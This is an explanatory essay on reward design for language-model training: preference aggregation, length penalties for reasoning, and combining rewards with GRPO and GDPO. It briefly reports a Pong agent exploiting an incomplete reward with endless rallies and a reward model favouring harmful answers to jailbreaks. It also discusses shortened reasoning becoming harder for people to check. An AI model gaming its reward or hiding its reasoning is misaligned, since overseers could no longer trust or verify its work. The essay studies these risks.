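Suppose raters split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, but choose A+ over A 90% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A. The reward model then predicts that raters will choose A+ over B 64% of the time instead of 50%, and A+ over A 76% of the time instead of 90%.

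Some interfaces let raters decline to choose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human choices between short video clips. Raters could mark two clips as equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers kept the ties but excluded the incomparable pairs, so the reward model's training data held no record that raters had found those clips hard to compare.

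Critics of parity have two main replies. One is that a ranking exists but we don't know it. The other is that "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it is indeterminate which of the usual relations holds. Defenders of the second reply add that everyone already accepts vagueness, so a fourth relation is unnecessary. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness and that she needs a further argument to exclude it.

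She also has to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable at all, so she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument is most plausibly a version of the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to make a difference and yet the heap eventually disappears. The objection looks serious, but it doesn't affect the small-improvement argument.

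For training, the main practical question is whether more data would help. Better-informed raters might find the ranking if the current raters only lack information, but there is no definite ranking to find if the answers are on a par or if "better" is vague.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that the choice of explanation also affects what a machine should do. In her view, a coin toss is permissible when the options are incomparable, or when how they compare is uncertain or indeterminate, but never when they are on a par. She wants designers to build machines that recognise such hard choices. Goodman (2021) goes further and argues that there are some choices that AI cannot and should not resolve. These arguments are more persuasive for choosing a career or a medical treatment than for choosing the tone of a reply, where either of two good answers would usually do.

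The larger risk for tone is a loss of variety. Suppose eight of GRPO's sixteen rollouts are brisk and score 0.80, while the other eight are gentle and score 0.82. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for eight wrong answers and eight right ones. If the scorer rates gentle answers slightly higher on most prompts, training will push the policy towards the gentle style, even if no rater would call it better.

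### Raters who want different things

Even if each rater can rank every answer, raters may rank them differently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when a developer fits one reward model to different raters' pooled choices. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

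Their main theorem is that the fitted scores put the options in the same order as a *Borda count*, a well-known voting rule. Apart from a rescaling that leaves the order unchanged, an option's count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any option any score, so real reward models will match its result only approximately.

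Suppose five raters compare three replies to a user whose program has crashed. Three raters rank the brisk reply first, the warm one second and the jokey one last. The other two rank the warm reply first, the jokey one second and the brisk one last.

| Reply | Wins against brisk | Wins against warm | Wins against jokey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Warm | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
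| Jokey | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The warm reply gets the highest score, although three of the five raters like the brisk one best. If the developer had never collected the jokey reply, the brisk one would have won by 60% to 40%. So the order of two tones can depend on a third that is nobody's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can also exploit the rule. If the three who prefer the brisk reply claim to like the jokey one more than the warm one, the warm reply's average falls to 40% and the brisk reply wins.

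Warm is an acceptable outcome here because nobody ranks it last. But the developer may not know that a vote took place or which rule decided it.

Comparisons also record which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant adds 1.2 points on average, but the answer that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer lower. Counting intensity is also risky, because it gives the most power to the people with the most extreme preferences.

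Under this result, not all disagreement is harmful. If hidden context acts like the same kind of random noise on every option, the fitted order generally matches the order by average value. Careless raters are therefore much less of a problem than two groups who consistently want different things. Comparison data offers no general fix for the second problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

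They tested a partial remedy on a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves had no information about which standard applied to each pair. They then gave it a safe and a harmful answer to each of a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. It scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

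The remedy is to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number, and to penalise answers whose low-end score is poor. With one version of this method, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The researchers measured these figures on reward models and did not train a chatbot against them. For tone, a developer could at least use a wide spread to spot replies that raters disagreed about. The spread would not settle the question of parity, since Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that a range of values cannot represent parity either.

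### Value capture

Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for something that can happen after people accept a metric. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and their surroundings offer a simplified version, often a number. That version comes to dominate the person's decisions without being adjusted to their own circumstances. This differs from Goodhart's law, which describes a measure becoming less useful, because value capture changes what the person wants.

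His opening example is a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, devices that count steps. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too little walking and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target. He also cites research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on rankings of US law schools. Before the rankings, applicants often had to consider what they wanted from schools with different missions, but afterwards most seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them.

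Nguyen's argument about metrics applies almost unchanged to training. Large institutions need measures that many people can apply in the same way, so they leave out whatever takes local knowledge to interpret. In a slightly fictionalised case from his own university, humanities staff agreed on targets for the number and diversity of posts. He wanted to push for creative work too, but nobody could track it over the years. An LLM judge loosens this constraint because it can assess whether each rollout is creative, but it still applies one model's idea of creativity to everyone.

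The problem of a metric dominating other values also applies to reinforcement learning. A person with a step counter still has reasons to go to the opera that are unrelated to counting steps, while a policy's updates depend only on the reward and, if the developer uses one, the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Nguyen's explanation of why people give in to metrics relies on human motives. Numbers feel trustworthy because they are familiar and easy to process. Clear goals relieve the confusion of ordinary values, and a shared metric makes it easy for people to justify themselves to others. Training does not depend on these motives, because an update changes the policy's parameters whether or not the target is attractive. The harm he describes is also specific to people, since he argues that they live better when they adjust their values to their own experience. A language model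 may lose some of the variety it learned from human writing, but it would take a separate argument to show that this variety amounted to the model's own values.

The motives do apply to developers. Nguyen describes academics who still say they care about truth and wisdom but judge each of their papers by its citations. A team could likewise say it wants good prose but choose every checkpoint by rubric score. Nguyen does not count it as capture when someone uses a step counter, checks after a few months whether they feel any healthier, and drops it if they don't. In training, this check falls to the developers, who can read the outputs and change the rubric.

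### Recognising a quality without defining it

The best reply to these doubts is that people often recognise a quality they cannot define, and a model can learn from their judgements. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where this is true. Raters picked the better of two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained, so raters could compare new clips as the agent's behaviour changed. The researchers used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

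In the best-known result from "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Raters made 900 comparisons in less than an hour and never had to specify joint angles or speeds.

The backflip example shows that people can teach a behaviour without defining it, but it leaves open whether a definition exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes it as unclear how anyone would write a reward for such behaviours by hand. But *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-coded backflip reward, which it credits to Christiano and colleagues, who wrote the earlier paper. Ziegler and colleagues trained language models to write "vividly descriptive" continuations, which is a better example for style because it is hard to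 imagine a formula for that quality.

This answers the worry about definition, because a developer who wants elegant prose needs only people who can tell which of two passages is more elegant, not a theory of elegance. It helps much less when people disagree. Members of the research team judged the backflips themselves, and people rarely argue about what a backflip looks like. When people disagree about elegance, as they do, the reward model pools their choices with the same Bradley–Terry formula that leads to the Borda count.

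Missing context also remains a problem, because a scorer can learn only from the information it receives. *Preference Transformer* (2023) extended the task to double backflips, for which the reward depends on how many times the robot has already turned. A reward model given only the current moment failed, but one also given earlier steps succeeded with 300 comparisons.

Training can also lead the policy to produce outputs unlike any the raters have judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains. Raters who can recognise good prose would likewise need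 to judge a model's later outputs as well as its early ones.

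## Experiments that reward shorter reasoning

Length is easier to score than tone or elegance because software can count tokens exactly. Developers also have a strong motive to reduce it, since reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and those tokens cost money.

A reward for correctness alone does not limit the length of an answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, point out that a correct answer earns the same reward in 50 tokens as in 2,000. Answers can therefore get longer or shorter during training. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, note that reinforcement learning tends to make them longer. But when Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, only for correctness and format, its answers to the 500 competition problems in MATH-500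 shrank from 5,553 tokens to 4,091, with accuracy unchanged at 88.8%.

Small details of the algorithm affect the drift. The original GRPO divides each rollout's update by the rollout's length, so training discourages each token in a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens only an eighth as strongly as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000. With this version and an earlier-stage Qwen model, Nohara and colleagues found that wrong answers became much longer than correct ones. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead.

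### Setting a target length

One approach is to choose a length and reward the model for reaching it. Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, describe L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that puts a token budget in the prompt and rewards both correctness and closeness to the budget. Their own length reward for an answer of $\ell$ tokens and a budget of $B$ is, apart from a scale factor,

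$$R_{\text{len}}(\ell) = \begin{cases} \ell/B & \text{if } \ell \le B \\ 2 - \ell/B & \text{if } B < \ell \le 2B \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > 2B \end{cases}$$

This reward peaks when the response length matches the budget, so a one-word answer receives almost nothing for its length. But wrong answers can receive the reward too. In one setting Hammoud and colleagues tried, length had a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.3. If each component has a maximum of 1, a wrong answer exactly on budget receives 0.6 from length and correctness combined, while a correct answer more than twice as long as the budget receives 0.3.

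One experiment reduced the token budget during training, from 256 to 87, so that the model could find a solution before learning to compress it. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B, tested on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Before this training, it scored 83.55% with 258 tokens per answer. Training with a constant budget of 87 gave 82.71% with 87 tokens per answer, and the shrinking budget gave 86.20% with 89.

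ThinkPrune, by Hou and colleagues, discards everything past a limit and lowers the limit in stages. In effect, the reward is 1 for a correct answer that finishes within the limit and 0 for anything else. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, preferred a gradual penalty that starts only above the target:

$$r = \text{clip}\left(\pm 1 - \lambda \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ell}{B} - 1\right),\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

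The first term is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. Wrong answers already have the minimum reward, so the penalty affects only correct ones. The strength $\lambda$ rises when the average answer is longer than the target and falls when it is shorter.

Li and colleagues also tested the published L1 and ThinkPrune models. The table gives averages over four sets of competition problems. The 1.5B model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and learned to reason by imitating R1.

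| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, original | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| L1 (Max version) | 32.0% | 2,893 |
| ThinkPrune | 31.4% | 5,369 |
| LEASH, target 4,000, constant λ | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| LEASH, target 4,000, adjusting λ | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | 75.5% | 19,553 |
| LEASH, target 12,000, adjusting λ | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| LEASH, target 8,000, adjusting λ | 70.1% | 12,042 |

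L1 cut tokens by more than 80% and lowered average accuracy by about one point. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.2% on AMC, the easiest of the four sets, but fell by about three points on each of the others. The stronger model also had less reasoning it could drop without losing accuracy, and it lost more than five points when LEASH shortened its answers by 38%.

### Comparing correct answers with each other

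A single target suits some questions better than others. Arora and Zanette (2025) instead compare each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same question. In the notation of Nohara and colleagues, slightly simplified, the reward is

$$R = c \left(1 - \alpha\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \mu}{s}\right)\right)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The reward is therefore positive for every correct answer and zero for every wrong one, however short.

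The four rollouts from the first section show the difference. The two correct answers have a mean length of 4,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 2,000. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and GRPO's formula for advantages, the results are:

| Rollout | Tokens | Standardised length | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2,000 | −1 | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| Correct, long | 6,000 | +1 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
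| Wrong, short | 1,000 | – | 0 | −0.98 |
| Wrong, long | 8,000 | – | 0 | −0.98 |

The flat penalty of 0.2 per 1,000 tokens made the short wrong answer more likely. This reward makes both wrong answers equally less likely. Even with $\alpha$ at 1, the long correct answer keeps a slightly positive advantage (0.06). If all four answers are wrong, all the rewards are zero and the policy does not learn to give shorter wrong answers.

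If all four answers are correct, GRPO still cancels $\alpha$, just as it canceled the size of the flat penalty. Arora and Zanette instead used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and does not divide by the standard deviation. With RLOO and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the 8,000-token answer would have an advantage of only −0.04, compared with −1.28 under GRPO.

DRPO, another method that Nohara and colleagues tested, never discourages a correct answer for its length. It gives each correct answer a weight of $e^{(1-\ell/C)/\lambda}$, where $C$ is the maximum length, and divides a fixed amount of encouragement among the correct answers in proportion to their weights. If $C$ is 16,000, the 2,000-token answer gets 56% of the encouragement when $\lambda$ is 1 and 92% when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

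### Adjusting for difficulty

Hard questions may need longer answers, so some designs relax the pressure to be brief on those questions. According to *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), ShorterBetter sets the target length for each question to that of its shortest correct rollout, which would be 2,000 tokens in the example. The target adapts to each question without anyone having to rate its difficulty, but a lucky guess in 50 tokens would set it at 50.

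Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) uses the share $p$ of rollouts in the group that are correct as a measure of how easy the question is:

$$R = c - \beta\, \ell \max\left(p, \frac{1}{G}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens and the group has 16 rollouts. The penalty per 1,000 tokens is 0.1 if all are correct, 0.025 if four are, and about 0.006 if one or none is. The penalty also applies to wrong answers. In a group with no correct answers, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction in the penalty, just as it cancelled $\alpha$, so the model is pushed towards brevity at full strength on the hardest questions unless the developer drops such groups.

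### How accuracy changes with length

Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of the same models with different penalties to see how accuracy depends on length. They trained the distilled 1.5B model with the Arora–Zanette reward, ALP and DRPO at several strengths, and Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base with only ALP. They also trained each model at least once with no penalty. All the models trained on mathematics, with 16 rollouts per question and a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and the distilled model also trained on programming.

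In most cases, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best ALP run of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the run without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The pattern persisted when the distilled model's evaluation limit was doubled to 64,000 tokens, so the fall did not come from long answers hitting the limit.

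One exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which did as well without a penalty as in its best penalised run, or slightly better. Another was AIME 2025, the hardest test, where both Qwen models kept improving as their answers grew longer, and the 4B model went from 13.3% to 21.5%.

To explain the peak, Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 or 64 answers per question and checked whether the most common one was correct. As answers grew longer, the most common answer was correct on more questions, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. Individual answers had become more scattered around it.

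A made-up example shows how both can happen. With short reasoning, a model answers one question correctly in all 16 samples and another in 6 of 16, giving the same wrong answer in the other ten. Its average accuracy is 69%, but its most common answer is right on only the first question. With longer reasoning, it answers the first question correctly in 11 samples and the second in 9. Its average accuracy falls to 63%, but its most common answer is now right on both questions.

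The best reasoning length therefore depends partly on how people use the model. If they ask once, the best length is the one at which individual answers are most reliable. Longer reasoning may work better if they take a majority vote over many answers, though each additional answer takes more compute.

### When answers become too short

Too much pressure can ruin a model. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps under eleven rewards, using the same data and settings each time. To separate the effect on correct and wrong answers, they wrote the reward as

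$$r = c + c\,\alpha\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) - (1-c)\,\beta\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

plus a point for correct formatting. Here $L$ is the maximum length, $\alpha$ is a bonus for short correct answers, which they set at 0.3, and $\beta$ controls what happens to wrong ones. The table gives MATH-500 results after the last step. ACOER is the method that they developed in response.

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
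|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| β = 0, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| β = 0, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |
| Same length penalty on all answers | 68.0% | 561 |
| ACOER | 88.4% | 2,134 |

Lee and colleagues blame length penalties that apply to wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, these penalties reward the shortest one, as in the first section's example. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, about 2.8% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. Dividing by the standard deviation limits each advantage to about 3.9 with 16 rollouts, although Lee and colleagues describe the advantages as growing without limit as the lengths converge. The danger is that a ten-token difference in length can count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

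This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. In the printed formula, a higher $\beta$ favours *longer* wrong answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a maximum of 8,192 tokens, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 8,000 tokens loses only 0.002. Either the formula has a sign error or something else caused those collapses. GRPO-LEAD, another reward that led to collapse, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. Only the reward with the same penalty on all answers clearly fits the mechanism.

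One of the two runs with no length signal on wrong answers also collapsed. Lee and colleagues attribute this to over-compressing correct answers, which may matter more than they suggest. If a model answers a question correctly 98% of the time, about 72% of its groups of 16 answers contain only correct ones, and in those groups length alone determines the update.

ALP offers a partial check, since it penalises wrong answers too. Most of Nohara and colleagues' ALP runs stayed stable. One failed but succeeded when they restarted it, and they linked the failure to a numerical mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. Their runs may have been too short to show a collapse, though. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 180 steps, while the collapses in Lee and colleagues' main comparison began between steps 600 and 1,000. (The steps were not the same size.)

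Failing to penalize long wrong answers can also make a model's answers longer. This happened when Nohara and colleagues tried GFPO, which trains on only the shortest half of the rollouts. They suspect that the training needed to penalize long wrong answers.

ACOER rewards brevity only in correct answers. The brevity bonus starts small and grows by 2% at a time, but shrinks by 5% whenever average accuracy has fallen by two points or more over the last 100 steps. ACOER also compares each answer's length with a running average for recent correct answers, so the standard changes as the model's answers get shorter. The result in the table is good, but it comes from a single run of one small model.

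A model can drift towards short answers during training even without a length reward. In an early test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues generated answers to 512 questions at a time and made several updates from each batch. Answers became shorter and scores fell. Making one update per batch stopped the decline. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a related risk when a system starts training before every answer is finished. Short answers finish first, so they dominate the early batches. DeepSeek discards some of these short answers to keep the model from learning to be too brief.

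### DeepSeek's adjustable effort

DeepSeek used a length penalty in a commercial product, V4.1-Flash, which it launched in September 2026. V4.1-Flash replaces V4's separate reasoning modes with an effort value from 1 to 100. DeepSeek places this value at the start of the model's instructions, with a note that higher values request more thorough reasoning.

During training, the model answers each question several times at each of a few effort levels. A rollout with $\ell$ reasoning tokens at effort $b$ receives its normal reward plus

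$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau}$$

$L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length and $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible deduction. The coefficient $k(b)$ equals $k_0$ at the lowest effort level, $b_{\min}$, and falls exponentially as effort rises, at a rate set by $\tau$. The next table uses made-up constants: $k_0 = 0.4$, $b_{\min} = 25$, $\tau = 25$, $L_{\text{norm}} = 10{,}000$ tokens and $C_{\max} = 0.5$.

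| Effort | Coefficient | Deduction for 5,000 tokens | Deduction for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 (capped) |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 75 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

DeepSeek compares each rollout only with others for the same question at the same effort level, so a long answer at effort 100 is never compared with a short one at effort 25. It subtracts the subgroup's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small penalty has a small effect even when all the answers are correct or all are wrong. This may help explain why DeepSeek can use the penalty even though it applies to wrong answers as well as correct ones.

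If the cap on the length penalty is smaller than the reward for a correct answer, it also ensures that every correct answer in the subgroup outranks every wrong one. However, once the penalty reaches the cap, extra length no longer increases it. With the constants above, a 30,000-token response at effort 25 receives the same penalty as a 13,000-token one.

DeepSeek explains the exponential with a simple model of how much reasoning is worthwhile. Another token is worth writing while it raises the chance of solving the problem by more than it costs, which is $k(b)/L_{\text{norm}}$. Suppose the benefit of each further token also decays exponentially, as $a\,e^{-\ell/s}$. Setting benefit equal to cost and taking logarithms gives the best length:

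$$\ell^* = s \ln\frac{a L_{\text{norm}}}{k_0} + \frac{s}{\tau}\,(b - b_{\min})$$

Each extra point of effort then adds the same number of tokens, $s/\tau$, so the setting's effect is predictable. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation that ignores the cap, and does not claim that measured lengths must increase linearly with effort.

In tests, raising effort from 25 to 100 multiplied output by about 2.5. DeepSWE consists of software engineering tasks, and Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that the model completes by typing computer commands.

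| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4% | 90.6% |

More than half of the rise in the eight-benchmark reasoning average comes from MathArena Apex, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Accuracy there rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as the average answer grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100. The score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose by only 1.3 points.

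DeepSeek recommends moderate effort for everyday work because settings between 60 and 80 keep most of the maximum setting's accuracy while using less than half as many tokens. API users can choose 50, 75 or 100. The effect on accuracy is less predictable for coding agents. When DeepSeek ran the model in three agent programs, more effort always produced longer output, but accuracy plateaued and dipped in most of the tests.

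These results show that one model can offer a range of trade-offs, including some it wasn't directly trained on. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares only different settings of that model and doesn't include a version trained without a length penalty, so the results don't show how much the penalty reduced performance.

### Hard problems and useful self-checking

A token count includes necessary tokens as well as wasted ones, so penalizing it can reduce accuracy. A developer who tunes the penalty on average accuracy could easily miss the loss. ACOER kept overall accuracy on MATH-500 within half a point of the original model. On the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale, it cut tokens by 79% and accuracy stayed at 97.7%. On the hardest fifth, it cut tokens by 53% and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

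Some newer methods try to penalise only unnecessary reasoning. Chang and colleagues found that models often reach an answer and then check it repeatedly. On MATH-500, the distilled 1.5B model's first complete answer matched its final one in 95.8% of cases. Across six benchmarks, the text after the answer had settled made up about 40% of the reasoning in correct responses and 43% in wrong ones. Their reward penalises only this text, not the checking of intermediate steps on the way to an answer.

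This is a better target than total length, but it is risky because the first answer changed in about 4% of cases, and a model can't predict which check will find a mistake. It is also hard to locate the point where the answer settles. A model that Chang and colleagues trained to do this picked the exact sentence 66.4% of the time, although most of its misses were close.

They report that the method shortened reasoning by 52.8% in a 1.5B model and raised accuracy by 16.3%. Some gains of this kind may come from finishing within the token limit. When they limited the original model to 8,192 tokens, an average of 23% of its unfinished responses on four benchmarks already contained the right answer, so a model that wrote less would score higher without reasoning any better.

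The same caution applies to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026). The method separates core tokens from redundant ones using the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave each token compared with the average for that response. One version then changes the advantages of individual tokens in correct answers, favouring core tokens and penalising redundant ones once the response is over a length limit. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

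| Model | Original accuracy | Original tokens | Trained accuracy | Trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B | 40.7% | 5,890 | 36.3% | 1,806 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 59.6% | 4,741 | 55.9% | 1,993 |
| Qwen-4B | 62.4% | 6,132 | 62.3% | 2,026 |
| Qwen-8B | 61.9% | 6,252 | 68.3% | 2,313 |

These savings are large, and the 8B model also became more accurate. But the evaluation again limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and the 8B model's answers on AIME had averaged 7,737 tokens before training, so the limit probably cut off many of them.

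Zeng and colleagues illustrate the value of confidence with the word "Wait" in one response. Near the start, the model was relatively confident when it wrote the word, and useful corrections followed. Later, it wrote the word with low confidence, reopened a step it had already confirmed, and wasted about 700 tokens. One response is weak evidence for a general rule, and low confidence may also be a good reason to check, especially on a hard problem.

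Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, made a more modest change to a method that already penalised unnecessary tokens, and tested it more carefully. They used a small classifier to label each passage by its role. They then reduced the penalty by up to 10% on passages that set out reasoning or constraints, and raised it by 10% on passages that repeated an earlier sentence exactly. Over five pairs of training runs on the distilled 1.5B model, answers became 3.1% shorter and accuracy stayed at about 62.07%. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. Penalising repetition alone produced almost none of the improvement, which suggests that the role of a passage matters. But the benefit was small, and they tested only one small model.

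### Whether people can still follow the reasoning

Reasoning that leads to the right answer may still be hard to read, which matters more to someone who has to check the answer than to someone who only wants it. DeepSeek's penalty counts only reasoning tokens, so it doesn't directly shorten the final reply.

Length pressure could plausibly make reasoning less readable, because an abbreviation or a bare equation uses fewer tokens than a sentence of explanation, and the correctness reward is the same for either. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read even without a length penalty. A KL penalty could keep a model's reasoning close to ordinary prose, but neither Li and colleagues nor Nohara and colleagues used one.

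There is little direct evidence on this. Hammoud and colleagues give an example in which several sentences about sharing pizzas become two lines of arithmetic, which most readers could still follow. Li and colleagues report that their model used far fewer phrases expressing second thoughts but kept the parts that plan and summarise. That is mildly reassuring, though it describes the text rather than what readers understand from it. Lee and colleagues warn of a risk, which they do not present as a finding, that shortening reasoning can reduce transparency and that a concise answer can hide brittle reasoning.

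Accuracy and token counts could both improve while the reasoning became unreadable, so they don't show whether people can still check it. A direct test would give people the original and shortened reasoning for the same wrong answers and compare how often they found the mistake.

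## Experiments that combine several rewards in one training run

The experiments on shorter reasoning combined at least two rewards, one for correctness and one for brevity. Developers usually add such rewards together and use GRPO to turn the total into an advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, Nvidia, January 2026) showed that this loses information before the model can learn from it.

### What adding the rewards loses

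Suppose a model earns one point for the right format and one for the right content, and GRPO compares two rollouts. Each rollout's total reward is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two rollouts | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The standard deviation in these figures is calculated with one less than the number of rollouts as the divisor. GRPO gives a rollout that earned both points the same advantage as one that earned a single point, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between rewards.

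Adding rewards together also hides which ones an answer earned. If a correct answer earns one point and an answer under the length limit earns another, a correct answer over the limit and a wrong answer under it both total 1, so GRPO encourages or discourages them equally.

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward $r_k$ separately and adds the results, with an optional weight $w_k$:

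$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

It then subtracts the training batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so that updates don't grow as the developer adds rewards. Without this normalization, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

An example with four rollouts shows what changes. The last column leaves out the batch step.

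| Rollout | Correct | Right format | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Only one rollout is correct, while two have the right format, so GDPO gives the correct one more credit.

Within a group, though, GDPO still combines the rewards as a weighted sum. It divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation, so the weights change from prompt to prompt. Differences in one reward can still cancel differences in another. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and claim that GDPO assigns them non-zero advantages. With equal weights, however, it assigns zero to all three, as GRPO does.

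Like GRPO, GDPO magnifies small differences, but it does so separately for each reward. A developer who adds a noisy style reward to a reliable correctness check should therefore probably give the style reward a low weight.

### GDPO's own experiments

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call software tools. Each output received a format reward of 0 or 1 for its structure and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 for how well its tool names and inputs matched a reference. They trained for 100 steps with four rollouts per question, repeated each experiment five times, and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

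| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
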